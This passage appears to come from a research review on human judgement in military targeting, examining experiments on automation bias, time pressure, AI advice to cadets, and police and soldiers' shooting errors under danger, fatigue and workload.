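The drone and luggage tasks resemble the work of an analyst who decides whether a picture contains a launcher. The officer who approves an attack instead accepts or rejects a proposal. The closest match to that decision is an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. An aid recommended an uninhabited vehicle for each of a series of missions, and participants accepted or rejected the advice after either 25 or 12 seconds. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and, according to Salatino and colleagues, caught fewer of the aid's errors.

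Tatasciore and Loft also varied how much of the aid's reasoning people could see. More explanation helped them use the advice accurately, but it did not remove the harm done by time pressure. Explanations also take time to read. Even this task leaves out most of what makes an approval difficult, because participants chose the best vehicle for a mission without having to ask whether the mission should happen.

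The order of events in targeting also matters. In the attack on the farm, the analyst, the officer and the operator all saw the label "launcher" before they had formed a view. Participants in Rieger and Manzey's first experiment also saw the aid's advice first, and the aid did not protect them against the effects of time pressure. The second experiment suggests that analysts should make a judgement before they see the label, but this would be hard to arrange properly because the software picked out the lorry in the first place, and an analyst who receives a picture without the label can still guess why it arrived.

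Time pressure may also affect whether people use automated help. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had people match Tomahawk missiles to missions in five minutes. Pressing a button produced a workable plan, though usually not the best one. In the time-pressured version, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving ninety seconds to plan again. The odds of pressing the button roughly doubled (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42), but the quality of the plans did not change significantly.

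The analysis included only 16 people, so their individual behavior is as informative as the average. Some refused to use an algorithm they knew was imperfect, and the researchers had the impression that the change of orders caused these people the most trouble. Several said afterwards that they should have pressed the button but had been under too much pressure to think of it. The best hurried plan came from someone who accepted the computer's solution and then altered one pair of missiles. Decision-support systems are supposed to work this way, but this participant knew that the plan broke none of the fixed rules and only had to improve it, whereas an officer looking at a possible launcher has no such guarantee.

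### Faces, tumours and drones

Recent experiments use more realistic advice and support a limited version of Rice's claim. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of face photographs for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants answered, saw the answer of a simulated recognition system, and then answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

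The verdict improved accuracy at every speed, and most when people had seen the faces only briefly. Some of that larger gain would occur without any change in attitude, since people who do worse alone have more to gain from good advice. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell at every speed. The system made only two errors at each speed, which is very few for judging whether people in a hurry are worse at catching them. An earlier version of the experiment with easier faces showed the same pattern, but the effects were not statistically significant.

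On average, participants with the system's help still did worse than the system alone, as in the luggage experiments. This is a good argument for removing the person if the aim is the highest average score on a fixed set of pictures. It is a weaker argument for doing so in an attack, where the operator may know things that the software doesn't, such as that a nearby farmer owns a lorry with a long box. Participants in the experiments had no such knowledge, so the results can't show how much it would help.

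Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of them with over fifteen years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts did this first alone and then, two weeks later, with advice from a working AI system. They judged half the images against a ten-second countdown.

The advice reduced the experts' average error, but it also moved some of their estimates across a 25% threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice moved an estimate from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong side. Correct advice did the reverse only 29 times. An aid can thus make estimates more accurate on average and still cause more wrong decisions than it prevents. The same could happen when an officer compares an estimate of civilian harm with a permitted limit.

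Time pressure did not change how often this happened: there were 19 such cases with the countdown and 19 without. The estimates in those cases were further off, however, by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19. To measure reliance more generally, the researchers compared the expert's first estimate *I*, the AI's advice *A* and the final estimate *F*:

reliance = |*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|).

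A score of 0 means the expert ignored the advice and 1 means they adopted it, so an expert who first says 20%, is told the AI's estimate is 40% and settles on 30% scores 0.5. The average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant increase. Some of the rise may not reflect reliance on the AI, because the formula counts changes in either direction. An expert who pays no attention to the AI and gives a slightly different answer two weeks later still scores above zero. Hurried estimates probably vary more, which would push the score up.

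More experienced experts relied less on the advice. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so an operator's confidence in a machine-assisted identification may not reliably indicate whether the operator has checked it.

Aids also differ in the kind of error they make. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) studied how an aid's tendency towards one kind of error affects trust and dependence when people steer simulated drones clear of collisions. Researchers in this field distinguish compliance, which means acting on a warning, from reliance in a narrower sense, which means doing nothing because no warning has come. Engineers who design a targeting program must also choose which kind of error to favour, and a single accuracy figure does not show their choice. If they set the program to miss as few launchers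 as possible, it will label more tractors as launchers, and operators may learn to discount its labels. If they set it to label only what is almost certain, operators may come to treat an unlabelled vehicle as harmless.

### A little knowledge of AI

Most of these samples are small, and many consist of students. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answer after receiving advice. The researchers attributed the advice to either a human analyst or an AI system and described it as more or less thoroughly tested.

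People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Over-reliance was greatest among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited skill overestimate their ability. Task difficulty, self-confidence and how the testing was described also affected the results.

If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could move people from mild distrust to peak over-reliance. But the researchers could not randomly assign how much people knew about AI. People who know a little about AI may differ in other ways, such as in their enthusiasm for technology, and a course might not turn a sceptic into an enthusiast. Skitka's second experiment suggests that a short course could help, since a brief lesson reduced one kind of error, but that lesson covered how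 people misuse aids rather than how the aids work. Researchers have since repeated the aircraft task at West Point.

### Evidence from tasks in which nobody dies

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows the right answer, decides when the machine will be wrong, and can give the same picture to people with and without advice. These controls make Skitka's comparison of identical events convincing. War records rarely allow them. In combat, investigators mostly learn of a machine's error after somebody has acted on it, and they seldom learn how often operators caught one.

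Participants in these experiments risk very little, and stakes change behaviour. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, people assigned unmanned vehicles to missions and could accept a small penalty to check the aid's advice with a calculator. When more money depended on the decision, they checked more often and rejected more of the wrong advice. The penalty for checking was fixed and small, however, so the result may not mean that operators with lives in their hands will be more careful than students. A missile team that takes another ten seconds to check may lose the launcher or come under fire, so higher stakes give it reason both to check and to act quickly.

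Laboratory tasks also tend to give participants a reliable way to check the automated advice. Skitka's students had gauges that were never wrong, so following the aid against them was clearly an error. An operator who doubts the label "launcher" has only a blurred video and perhaps a radio report, either of which may also be wrong. Overruling the machine then takes more judgement than looking at another part of the screen. The students' results may therefore overstate how often operators would catch the machine's errors in targeting, even though trained operators should do better than students at other parts of the job.

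Error rates also differ between the laboratory and the field. Experimenters need enough errors to count, so their aids are typically wrong between one time in twenty and one time in five. An operator whose software mislabels one object in a thousand may stop looking for errors, while one whose software fails repeatedly in a new landscape may stop using it. It would be a mistake to apply a figure such as 35% or 7% to either operator. The evidence that people miss errors they could have caught is much firmer, because it recurs with students, pilots and pathologists on quite different tasks.

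The experiments also don't reproduce the changes that can happen during a missile's flight, because the right answer about a suitcase, a pair of faces or a tissue sample stays the same.

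## Experiments with cadets, soldiers and officers

Legal and ethical writers often assume that soldiers will approve whatever a targeting system recommends. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) objects that these writers frequently offer no evidence and overlook research on people's reluctance to rely on machines when the stakes are high. The students, pilots and pathologists in the laboratory experiments missed errors they could have caught, but soldiers train for decisions about force and may treat a machine's advice differently.

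### How often cadets follow wrong advice

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task from the nine-country experiment to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Cadets judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. After five untimed practice rounds, they did ten more with 10 or 7 seconds for each identification. In most of these ten, they could change their answer after advice from an AI system or a human analyst. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under from the nine-country sample who had been to university.

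The researchers measured automation bias using only the five easier rounds. In the harder rounds, a feature of the aircraft was hidden, so nobody could check the advice against the picture.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds in which someone switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
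| Estimated share of the rounds in which the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The two sets of percentages have different denominators. The lower pair, 3.9% and 9.0%, includes rounds in which the AI was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. Leaving those rounds out roughly doubles the rates, because the AI was right about half the time. The higher pair is also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and people's knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

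Neither pair shows how often people changed a right answer after wrong advice, because the denominator includes rounds in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI. If cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as they were during practice, excluding those rounds would raise the 8.3% to about 11%.

That is still far below the rate for Skitka's students, who followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions. Part of the difference may be that participants in the aircraft task committed to an answer before they saw any advice, and the screen then reminded them of it. An officer who receives a picture already labelled "launcher" has no earlier answer to stick to.

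It is less clear why cadets did better than civilians. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped. The cadets did know more about AI. If that knowledge had protected them, one would expect people who knew more to make fewer errors, but knowing more did not predict fewer errors once the researchers controlled for group. Other differences could be responsible. The cadets were volunteers, fewer than half of those invited, and may have cared more about a military task.

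The samples also come from different years, with the civilians tested in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little, because identifying an aircraft's shape requires no knowledge of technology, but they accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI comes from the intervening years. Civilians also got only 52% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would give 50%, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment for practice scores should remove some of that problem, but a new civilian sample would be better.

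Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made no significant difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-judged trust. However, the researchers set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the other. The cadets had no way to know that, and it was sensible of them to believe the description. A supplier could exploit the same trust by exaggerating how much testing it had done.

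### Refusing advice and distrusting it

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the civilians'. On those figures, cadets rejected good advice more than ten times as often as they accepted bad advice, which would be a serious obstacle to getting soldiers to use accurate software.

The measure doesn't support that conclusion. It counts every round in which the AI was right and the participant's answer stayed the same. A cadet who answered "hostile", saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer would therefore count as averse. The researchers say they selected rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but the analysis includes too many rounds for that. It has 516, nearly all of the roughly 524 that would be expected to include AI advice of any kind, given 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine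 experimental conditions.

By a rough estimate, cadets may have turned down a useful correction about half the time. The AI was right in about 258 of their rounds, and in 229 of those the cadet made no change. If cadets were already right 77% of the time, as in the practice rounds, they already agreed with the AI in about 199 of the 229. That leaves some 30 refusals out of about 59 rounds in which a mistaken cadet received the right answer. The true share could well be higher, since the practice rounds had no time limit and cadets in a hurry were probably wrong more often.

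Even a real refusal doesn't necessarily mean that a participant distrusts machines. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish distrust from participants' confidence in their own first answers.

Stronger evidence of distrust comes from two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, described in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The difference was especially large when expected civilian harm was high. Shereshevsky reports that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

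The result is good evidence that soldiers don't give a machine special authority. It doesn't establish that they approve the right number of its recommendations. Suppose officers approve 80% of the strikes that human analysts propose and 70% of those that software proposes. They prefer the human source, but if only 60% of the software's proposals deserve approval, they are still approving too many of them. Researchers can compare approval rates without knowing which proposals were wrong, but they need to know that to detect excess approvals.

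According to the study's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*, explanations reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. Shereshevsky makes the stronger claim that more detailed information eliminated the gap between the human and machine sources.

That is an improvement when the software is right, but an explanation might also make a mistake more convincing. In the attack on the farm lorry, software could have listed the length of the box, its angle and recent rocket fire from the same valley as reasons, and all three could be true even if the lorry was carrying irrigation pipes.

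A commenter on Schneier's post wondered whether the participants behaved differently because researchers were watching, given disputed press reports that Israeli operators approved some targets in as little as twenty seconds. The experiment can't settle this, because people who know they are in a study of AI and judgement have an obvious reason to look careful, and they aren't under pressure from a commander waiting for the next target.

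### Labels that made no measurable difference

Australian officer cadets paid so little attention to an AI's labels that the labels had no detectable effect on their shooting. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) had 81 cadets play a gunner who protects colleagues on a reconnaissance mission by controlling a weapon from a shelter 500 metres away. In each clip of about twenty seconds, a stranger appeared near one of the colleagues and eventually produced an object. Cadets could fire by clicking a mouse, but only after positively identifying hostile intent.

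In one series of clips, the stranger had either a rifle or an unusually shaped camera, and in the other, either a gun or a phone. Some clips had right or wrong labels like those of image-recognition software, and others had none. Each cadet watched twelve clips. The first 54 cadets saw clear footage. When the labels had no effect on them, the researchers suspected that the clips were too easy, so they darkened and blurred the footage for another 27 cadets. The labels still had no significant effect.

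The object mattered much more. The table gives the researchers' estimates of how often cadets made the right decision when the label was wrong. In the rifle and camera clips, the estimates are for a stranger in military clothing.

| Object | Right decision | Clear footage | Blurred footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle | Shoot | 94% | 87% |
| Camera | Hold fire | 32% | 20% |
| Gun | Shoot | 92% | 96% |
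| Phone | Hold fire | 86% | 74% |

By these estimates, cadets shot the person with the camera about two-thirds of the time when the footage was clear and four-fifths when it was blurred. They recognised a phone far more reliably, perhaps because they see phones every day.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that cadets hesitated to fire. They report success rates in clear footage of 96% for holding fire and 69% for shooting, which they take to mean that cadets held fire in 96% of the clips where they should have, and shot in 69% of the clips where they should have. That interpretation contradicts their own estimates. The figures make sense if they are instead the share of each choice that was correct. On that reading, cadets who held fire were right 96% of the time, and about three in ten of the cadets' shots were at somebody unarmed.

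Their overall accuracy also suggests that these cadets were too ready to shoot. They made the right decision in 77.6% of the clear clips. If half the clips showed an armed person, as the design implies, cadets fired at about 94% of the armed people and 39% of the unarmed ones. In blurred footage the figures would be 90% and 51%.

Several features of the experiment may explain why the labels made so little difference. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues point out in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that the briefing warned cadets that labels could be wrong. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing a mistake. Ignoring them was reasonable, since half the labels were wrong. Cadets also had time to look for themselves, and some complained that the clips lacked urgency.

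The experiment could also have missed a real effect. In the blurred round, 27 cadets made only 162 decisions in each series. The analysis estimates one average effect of labelling for each series, although a correct label should help most with the camera and hardly at all with the rifle. An earlier pilot by the same team suggested that labels have some influence.

The cadets' own accounts are inconclusive. In 45% of the blurred clips with a wrong label, they reported that the label had harmed their decision, although their decisions showed no significant effect. They were also overwhelmingly confident when they were wrong, and more confident with blurred footage than with clear footage.

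Dobos and colleagues take the results as a warning about under-reliance on software. They suggest that people have trusted their eyes all their lives and may go on doing so even when software provides useful information. That habit would have led to the death of the person with the camera, even with a correct label on the screen.

### Advice on whether to attack

The American and Australian cadets had to identify an object or judge what a stranger was about to do. An officer approving a strike must also decide whether the military gain justifies the likely harm. That question can't be settled by looking more closely at the picture, so advice may have more influence on the officer's decision than it had on the cadets' answers.

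Salatino and colleagues have studied such decisions with cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version of their task, which used a radar grid of 2,500 squares. A hundred squares each held ten allied soldiers, and one might hold an enemy. Leaving the enemy alone led to five allied deaths, while attacking could kill any allies who were too close.

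In a later experiment, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), the same team had cadets decide on drone attacks without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. When an attack was morally difficult, the AI's input influenced the cadets' decisions. Cadets also felt less responsible when working with either AI.

This finding points in the opposite direction from the Australian results, but it isn't clear proof of automation bias. The published summary doesn't state how large the influence was. The difficult cases had no agreed right answer, so a cadet who moved towards the AI's view had not necessarily made a mistake. The worry is that an officer might attack on one system's advice but hold fire on another's in the same situation. The company that set the software's level of caution would then have made part of a decision that the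 law assigns to the officer.

Salatino and colleagues next tested whether time pressure makes this worse. They gave 36 cadets and officers either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with and without AI advice, and expected them to rely more on the advice with the shorter deadline. Participants attacked in 96% of the cases where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it was clearly wrong and 60% of the difficult ones. The researchers report that neither the AI advice nor the deadline affected these rates.

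Participants could have relied on the AI a good deal and still produced such a result, because the analysis counts attacks, not how often people agreed with the AI. If the AI recommended attacking in some difficult cases and holding fire in others, participants could have followed every recommendation without changing the total number of attacks.

On a scale from −100 to 100, participants' average rating of how responsible they felt fell from 75 without AI to 69 with it, and from 73 with the longer deadline to 71 with the shorter one. Salatino and colleagues suggest that time pressure may lead to over-reliance on AI, but participants could feel slightly less responsible and still judge each case as carefully.

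*Robots in the moral loop* (2025) compared an AI adviser with a human one, which none of the Belgian experiments did. In the study, 62 American cadets spent three months doing command exercises with either a robot or a human assistant, then chose among five ways of trading soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. When the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. Of those 30 cadets, 28 changed again when the assistant recommended protecting civilians instead, and 16 ended up with their original answer.

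These cadets were open to persuasion, but advice from a machine changed their minds no more often than advice from a person. No group answered the question again without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds just because they had thought about it for longer.

### Whether soldiers defer or resist

The experiments' results are more compatible than the labels "automation bias" and "algorithm aversion" suggest. Cadets mostly kept to their own view when they could see the object for themselves, but were easier to influence when deciding how many deaths to accept. A soldier could do both in one attack, by insisting that the lorry is a launcher and then accepting the software's assessment that the risk to the farmhouse is tolerable.

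The Israeli participants preferred human sources, while cadets in the two American experiments responded about equally to machines and people. The stakes may explain the difference, since the Israeli participants' reluctance was strongest when many civilians might die. Their experience may also matter. Nobody has yet given both groups the same task.

The accuracy of the advice probably matters more than any of these factors. At West Point and in Australia, the machine was wrong about as often as it was right, so ignoring it was good judgement, and an army would not buy such a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. The cadets' resistance to bad advice may therefore not last once they work with software that is right 98% of the time.

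The West Point experiment also tested only for errors of commission, not for errors of omission.

An officer who knows how far to trust the software can still approve whatever it recommends if superiors require it. Kahn and colleagues note that standard procedures might instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An experiment on individuals would not reveal this organisational cause, and Kahn and colleagues suggest testing teams instead.

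### From the screen to a weapon release

No one in these experiments was asked to launch an autonomous weapon. Shekh, Wiggins and Morrison (2025), in *Operator decision-making in the deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, screened 642 publications for research on what affects the decision to launch one. They found none that directly examined how operators in the field make that decision. Most were about governing, designing or developing the weapons.

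A cadet who is good at recognising aircraft may have no particular skill at judging what a searching weapon might find. Shekh and colleagues list training, unit culture and operational demands among the influences that researchers have not yet studied.

Most of the experiments also relied on cadets, who are typically in their early twenties and still training to be officers. Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with sergeants and with mid-career and late-career officers. Older officers have more experience with which to judge a machine's advice, but they may have trained before such machines existed.

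The experiments were safe and short. The gunner's shelter in the Australian experiment was imaginary, and no participant risked being shot if they hesitated. The Australian session took about twenty minutes, and the West Point survey took a median of twelve minutes. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues acknowledge that real operations can last for hours and that fatigue would then affect decisions.

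Repetition over months could matter even more. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that might find a hundred lawful targets in a year with an AI system that could produce fifty in a day. Over that many recommendations, soldiers could gain or lose trust in the software. The three-month American study comes closest to testing this, but it measured the effect of advice only at the end, so it can't show whether cadets became more or less critical over time.

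Participants also did not have to think about a weapon in flight. The Australian clips ended when the cadet fired, and participants at West Point saw still pictures of aircraft. No one had to predict what a scene would look like thirty seconds later, or notice during that time that they had made a mistake.

Researchers could test this with a small change to the Australian task. The clip would continue for half a minute after the shot, the stranger would raise the camera to take a photograph, and half the cadets would have a button to call off the attack. The proportion who pressed it in time would show how much an abort window helps someone who is already sure of the target.

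## Fear, fatigue and workload in decisions to shoot

The cadets were never in danger, but police researchers have studied decisions made in danger by shooting plastic bullets at their participants. Their experiments give good evidence of how danger affects a decision to fire, but danger is only one of the pressures in dynamic targeting. A missile team near the front may be under fire. An analyst watching drone video from another country is safe, but may have more to follow than one person can manage. A commander may be safe and well staffed but know that superiors expect results by evening.

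Fear, fatigue and workload can occur together, as danger and overload did in the control room of the US cruiser Vincennes before its crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They need to be treated separately because a remedy for one may not relieve another. For example, moving an operator away from the front removes the danger but does not reduce the workload.

### Police officers under fire

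In *Shoot or don't shoot?* (2012), Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans showed 36 police officers life-size videos of suspects who appeared suddenly and either fired a gun or surrendered with empty hands. Each officer took the test twice. In one test, an air cannon shot plastic bullets at the officer's legs when an armed suspect appeared, and hit each officer five to seven times. In the other, the officers knew the cannon was off.

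Danger from the cannon made officers more likely to shoot surrendering suspects. They shot about 12% of them with the cannon off and about 18% with it on, according to *The Anxiety Bias*, a newsletter's summary of the experiment. With it on, they still shot the armed suspects, but 26 milliseconds sooner on average and a little less accurately.

The researchers concluded that frightened officers acted more on what they expected to see. Their attention doesn't seem to have narrowed, since the twenty who wore eye trackers showed almost no change in where they looked or for how long. Wrongful shots also came about 100 milliseconds faster than correct ones, so many officers had probably fired before they could make out the suspect's hands.

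A missile operator with forty seconds has time to look at the whole object, and so may not make this kind of snap error. But expectation can last much longer than half a second, and an operator whose order mentions a "launcher" already expects to see one.

Danger may affect what people do more than what they say they would do. In *Effects of threat on police officers' shooting behavior*, a suspect approached officers with either a plastic knife or an electric one. Officers fired earlier when the suspect had the electric knife, but the type of knife didn't affect when they called out that they would shoot, or their estimates of distance. Experiments in which people click a mouse or answer a survey, as most of the cadets did, may therefore underestimate the effect of fear.

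Anxiety was also associated with poorer teamwork skills in simulated arrests. In *Effects of threat, trait anxiety and state anxiety on police officers’ actions*, Renden, Landman and colleagues (2017) found that more anxious officers communicated worse and used force that was less proportionate. Some may have become anxious because the arrest was going badly. If anxiety caused the poorer communication, it could also be a problem for a missile team, which depends on the command post for most of its information.

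In *A Reasonable Officer* (Baldwin, Bennell and colleagues, 2022), a larger study with a more realistic scene, 122 Canadian officers went to a mock apartment, each wearing a belt that could deliver an electric shock if a suspect's laser hit them. They met a man holding a knife and threatening to harm himself. Later, a bystander quickly pointed a phone at them while saying that it was recording. The officers' heart rates reached an average of 150 beats a minute.

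Thirty-four officers, or 28%, shot at least one of these people when they shouldn't have. Fourteen shot the man while he was threatening only himself, 25 shot the bystander, and five of these officers did both. Officers with a stronger physical stress response were more likely to shoot the man with the knife, but stress didn't predict who would shoot the bystander.

Shooting the bystander was a mistake about what an object was, like mistaking pipes for a launcher. The officers who shot the man with the knife could see the knife but misjudged whether it justified lethal force. If stress mainly affects the judgement about force, better cameras won't help much. But the analysis rests on only 14 such errors, and the study had no calm version of the scenario for comparison, so nobody knows how many officers would have made the same errors without the stress.

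### Soldiers in training fights

In force-on-force training, soldiers shoot at each other with ammunition that hurts but doesn't kill. Biggs, Hamilton and colleagues (2021), in *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, followed 24 US soldiers and Marines through such a course. At the start, each man cleared a building containing one armed attacker, one aggressive but unarmed person and one passive unarmed person. All 24 shot the attacker, but seven also shot someone unarmed.

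During the course, pairs of men fought at close range for about 28 minutes, including breaks, and took an average of 69 hits each. Immediately afterwards, they estimated that the exercise had lasted about 15 minutes and that they had taken about 26 hits. A week later, their time estimates had fallen to 11 minutes. The men who had shot an unarmed person in the earlier test underestimated the most.

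Real shootings also distort perception. The National Institute of Justice's *Police Responses to Officer-Involved Shootings* covers 80 officers who had shot people in 113 incidents. Most reported distortions of time, distance, sight or sound, and a few could not remember firing. An operator under fire may therefore be unable to report reliably how long a check took or whether it happened.

Soldiers also shoot at images of unarmed people in tests that involve no danger. In *Examining cognition in action*, Zanesco, Denkova and colleagues (2025) showed 356 US soldiers at two bases life-size still images for one second each. The soldiers fired at 29% of the images of unarmed people at one base and 22% at the other.

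Some of these studies count the people who made an error, and others count the errors. The table converts both to a share of the chances participants had to shoot somebody harmless. For the Canadian study, it assumes every officer met both the man with the knife and the bystander.

| Experiment | Danger to the participant | Harmless people shot |
|---|---|---|
| Nieuwenhuys and colleagues, cannon off | None | 12% |
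| Nieuwenhuys and colleagues, cannon on | Plastic bullets | 18% |
| Baldwin and colleagues | Electric shocks | 16% |
| Biggs and colleagues, before training | Painful training rounds | 17% |
| Zanesco and colleagues | None | 22% and 29% |

The highest rates come from an experiment in which nobody was in danger. The soldiers saw 25 armed people and only five unarmed ones, and had a second to respond, so firing at once was usually right. Differences between experiments therefore depend heavily on how researchers design the test. The cannon experiment is a better measure of the effect of danger because the same officers took the same test with and without it.

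It's also hard to predict from cortisol, a stress hormone, or heart rate who will make a mistake. Among Biggs's soldiers, those whose cortisol rose more tended to be less aware of what was happening in the fight. Yet *A systematic review of resilient performance in defence and security settings* describes a study at a US Army survival school in which soldiers whose cortisol rose more did better under mock interrogation. In the Canadian study, heart rate was unrelated to performance, so monitoring operators' pulses would give a command post little basis for deciding whom to relieve.

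### Lost sleep

Exhaustion can impair a soldier's judgement without impairing their aim. *The effect of sleep restriction on cognitive performance in elite cognitive performers*, a review, includes a 2019 experiment by Smith and colleagues with 15 soldiers. After one night of two hours' sleep, the soldiers made more errors telling friends from foes during a demanding shooting task. After a second such night, they also detected fewer high-value targets. Their accuracy in hitting foes didn't change significantly on either day. A commander who tested tired soldiers only on a firing range might therefore think them fit to fight.

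A newer experiment found no such effect. In *A virtual reality test to evaluate dismounted soldiers’ cognitive and psychomotor performance* (Koedijk, Landman and colleagues, 2026), 32 Dutch soldiers cleared virtual rooms before and after a night without sleep, and they did not shoot more unarmed people the second time. But the second set of rooms mirrored the first, so practice may have hidden any harm from sleep loss. The soldiers also took the test in the morning, when sleep loss does less harm than at night.

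Longer operations affect cognition as well as shooting. *Effects of β‐alanine supplementation on physical performance, cognition, endocrine function, and inflammation* cites research by Lieberman and colleagues in which vigilance, reaction time and short-term memory deteriorated over four days of sustained operations. An operator needs vigilance to use an abort window and short-term memory to keep track of people who have walked behind a building.

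US Navy personnel in Afghanistan said they slept 5.9 hours a day but needed 6.8 to feel rested, according to *Sleep and PTSD in the Military Forces*. Those who slept less were more likely to say they had caused an accident or made an error that affected the mission. Lack of sleep may not have caused these mistakes, because the hardest jobs may both allow less sleep and present more chances to make a mistake.

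### Safe but overworked

Mental load alone can make people shoot too readily. In *Effects of reinforcement sensitivity, impulsivity, and working memory on shoot/don’t shoot performance*, Horn, Paletta and colleagues (2025) gave police officers and civilians a complex dispatch message to process during a shooting test. Participants fired faster and more accurately than under a normal load, but wrongly shot more people. The officers under the cannon also became faster and made more wrongful shots, so mental load and fear may lead to similar errors. The message may also have changed what participants expected to see.

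Overload may also affect how people who operate machines use automated help. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators with an average of nearly 2,200 flight hours. In each five-minute trial, they had to monitor systems, handle communications, track a target and manage resources all at once. They could hand any task to the automation at any time, and a prompt to do so appeared when their performance slipped.

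The aviators were more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high. They used the automation about equally often whether it was 70% or 90% reliable, and their stated trust in it didn't predict how much they used it. If targeting works the same way, an overloaded operator will accept more of the software's suggestions without being more selective about them, and asking operators how much they trust the software won't reveal the problem.

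That inference calls for caution. Accepting help when overloaded is often sensible, and the aviators' scores did improve as they used the automation more. Five minutes is also a short time to notice that a system fails three times in ten rather than once. With 17 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of reliability, and none of them had a weapon.

In *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation*, Lin (2017) used a task closer to operating armed drones. Participants supervised several simulated drones and authorised weapon releases as part of their work. More frequent events raised their distress and workload, even though they were in no danger. A higher level of automation changed how much they relied on it but didn't reduce their workload. The aviators' workload ratings didn't fall with greater use of automation either. An army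 that gives each operator more drones because it expects software to share the work may find that the software doesn't reduce the operator's workload much.

The US Army has also measured stress and firing times in crews controlling an armed robot, though only in simulation. Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, analysed 12 pairs of West Point cadets. In each pair, one cadet drove a robotic vehicle and the other aimed and fired its gun, with some automated help in finding and tracking targets. Targets stayed in view for 100 seconds in the first exercise and 50 in the second.

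Halving the time didn't lower the crews' scores, which averaged 61 out of 100 in the first exercise and 65 in the second. The average time from noticing a target to firing at it fell from about 32 seconds to 20. These results don't show that the crews could do without the extra time, because they had received only five minutes of training and all did the longer exercise first. They therefore had more practice by the second exercise, which they also rated as less mentally demanding. Results varied widely between crews, with one crew's average rising from 53 to 96 and another's falling from 79 to 38.

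The scoring rewarded quick hits, and the researchers report no measure of shots at harmless targets. A crew that became faster by looking less carefully could have scored well.

The gunners reported more distress and a heavier workload than the drivers, who sat in the same laboratory and were just as safe. Responsibility for firing may be stressful in itself, but the gunners also had a harder job.

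These experiments tested operators who faced no threat of being hit, and police and soldiers who were under threat but weren't operating a machine. A drone crew in Ukraine that flies by video within range of enemy artillery may have to operate a machine while under threat. The experiments can't show whether the two effects add up, or whether a crew absorbed in its screens stops noticing the danger.

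### Commanders who need results

These experiments provide even less evidence about commanders under pressure to get results. The robot study included a commander, but a retired Army gunner on the research team played the role so that every crew would receive the same orders.

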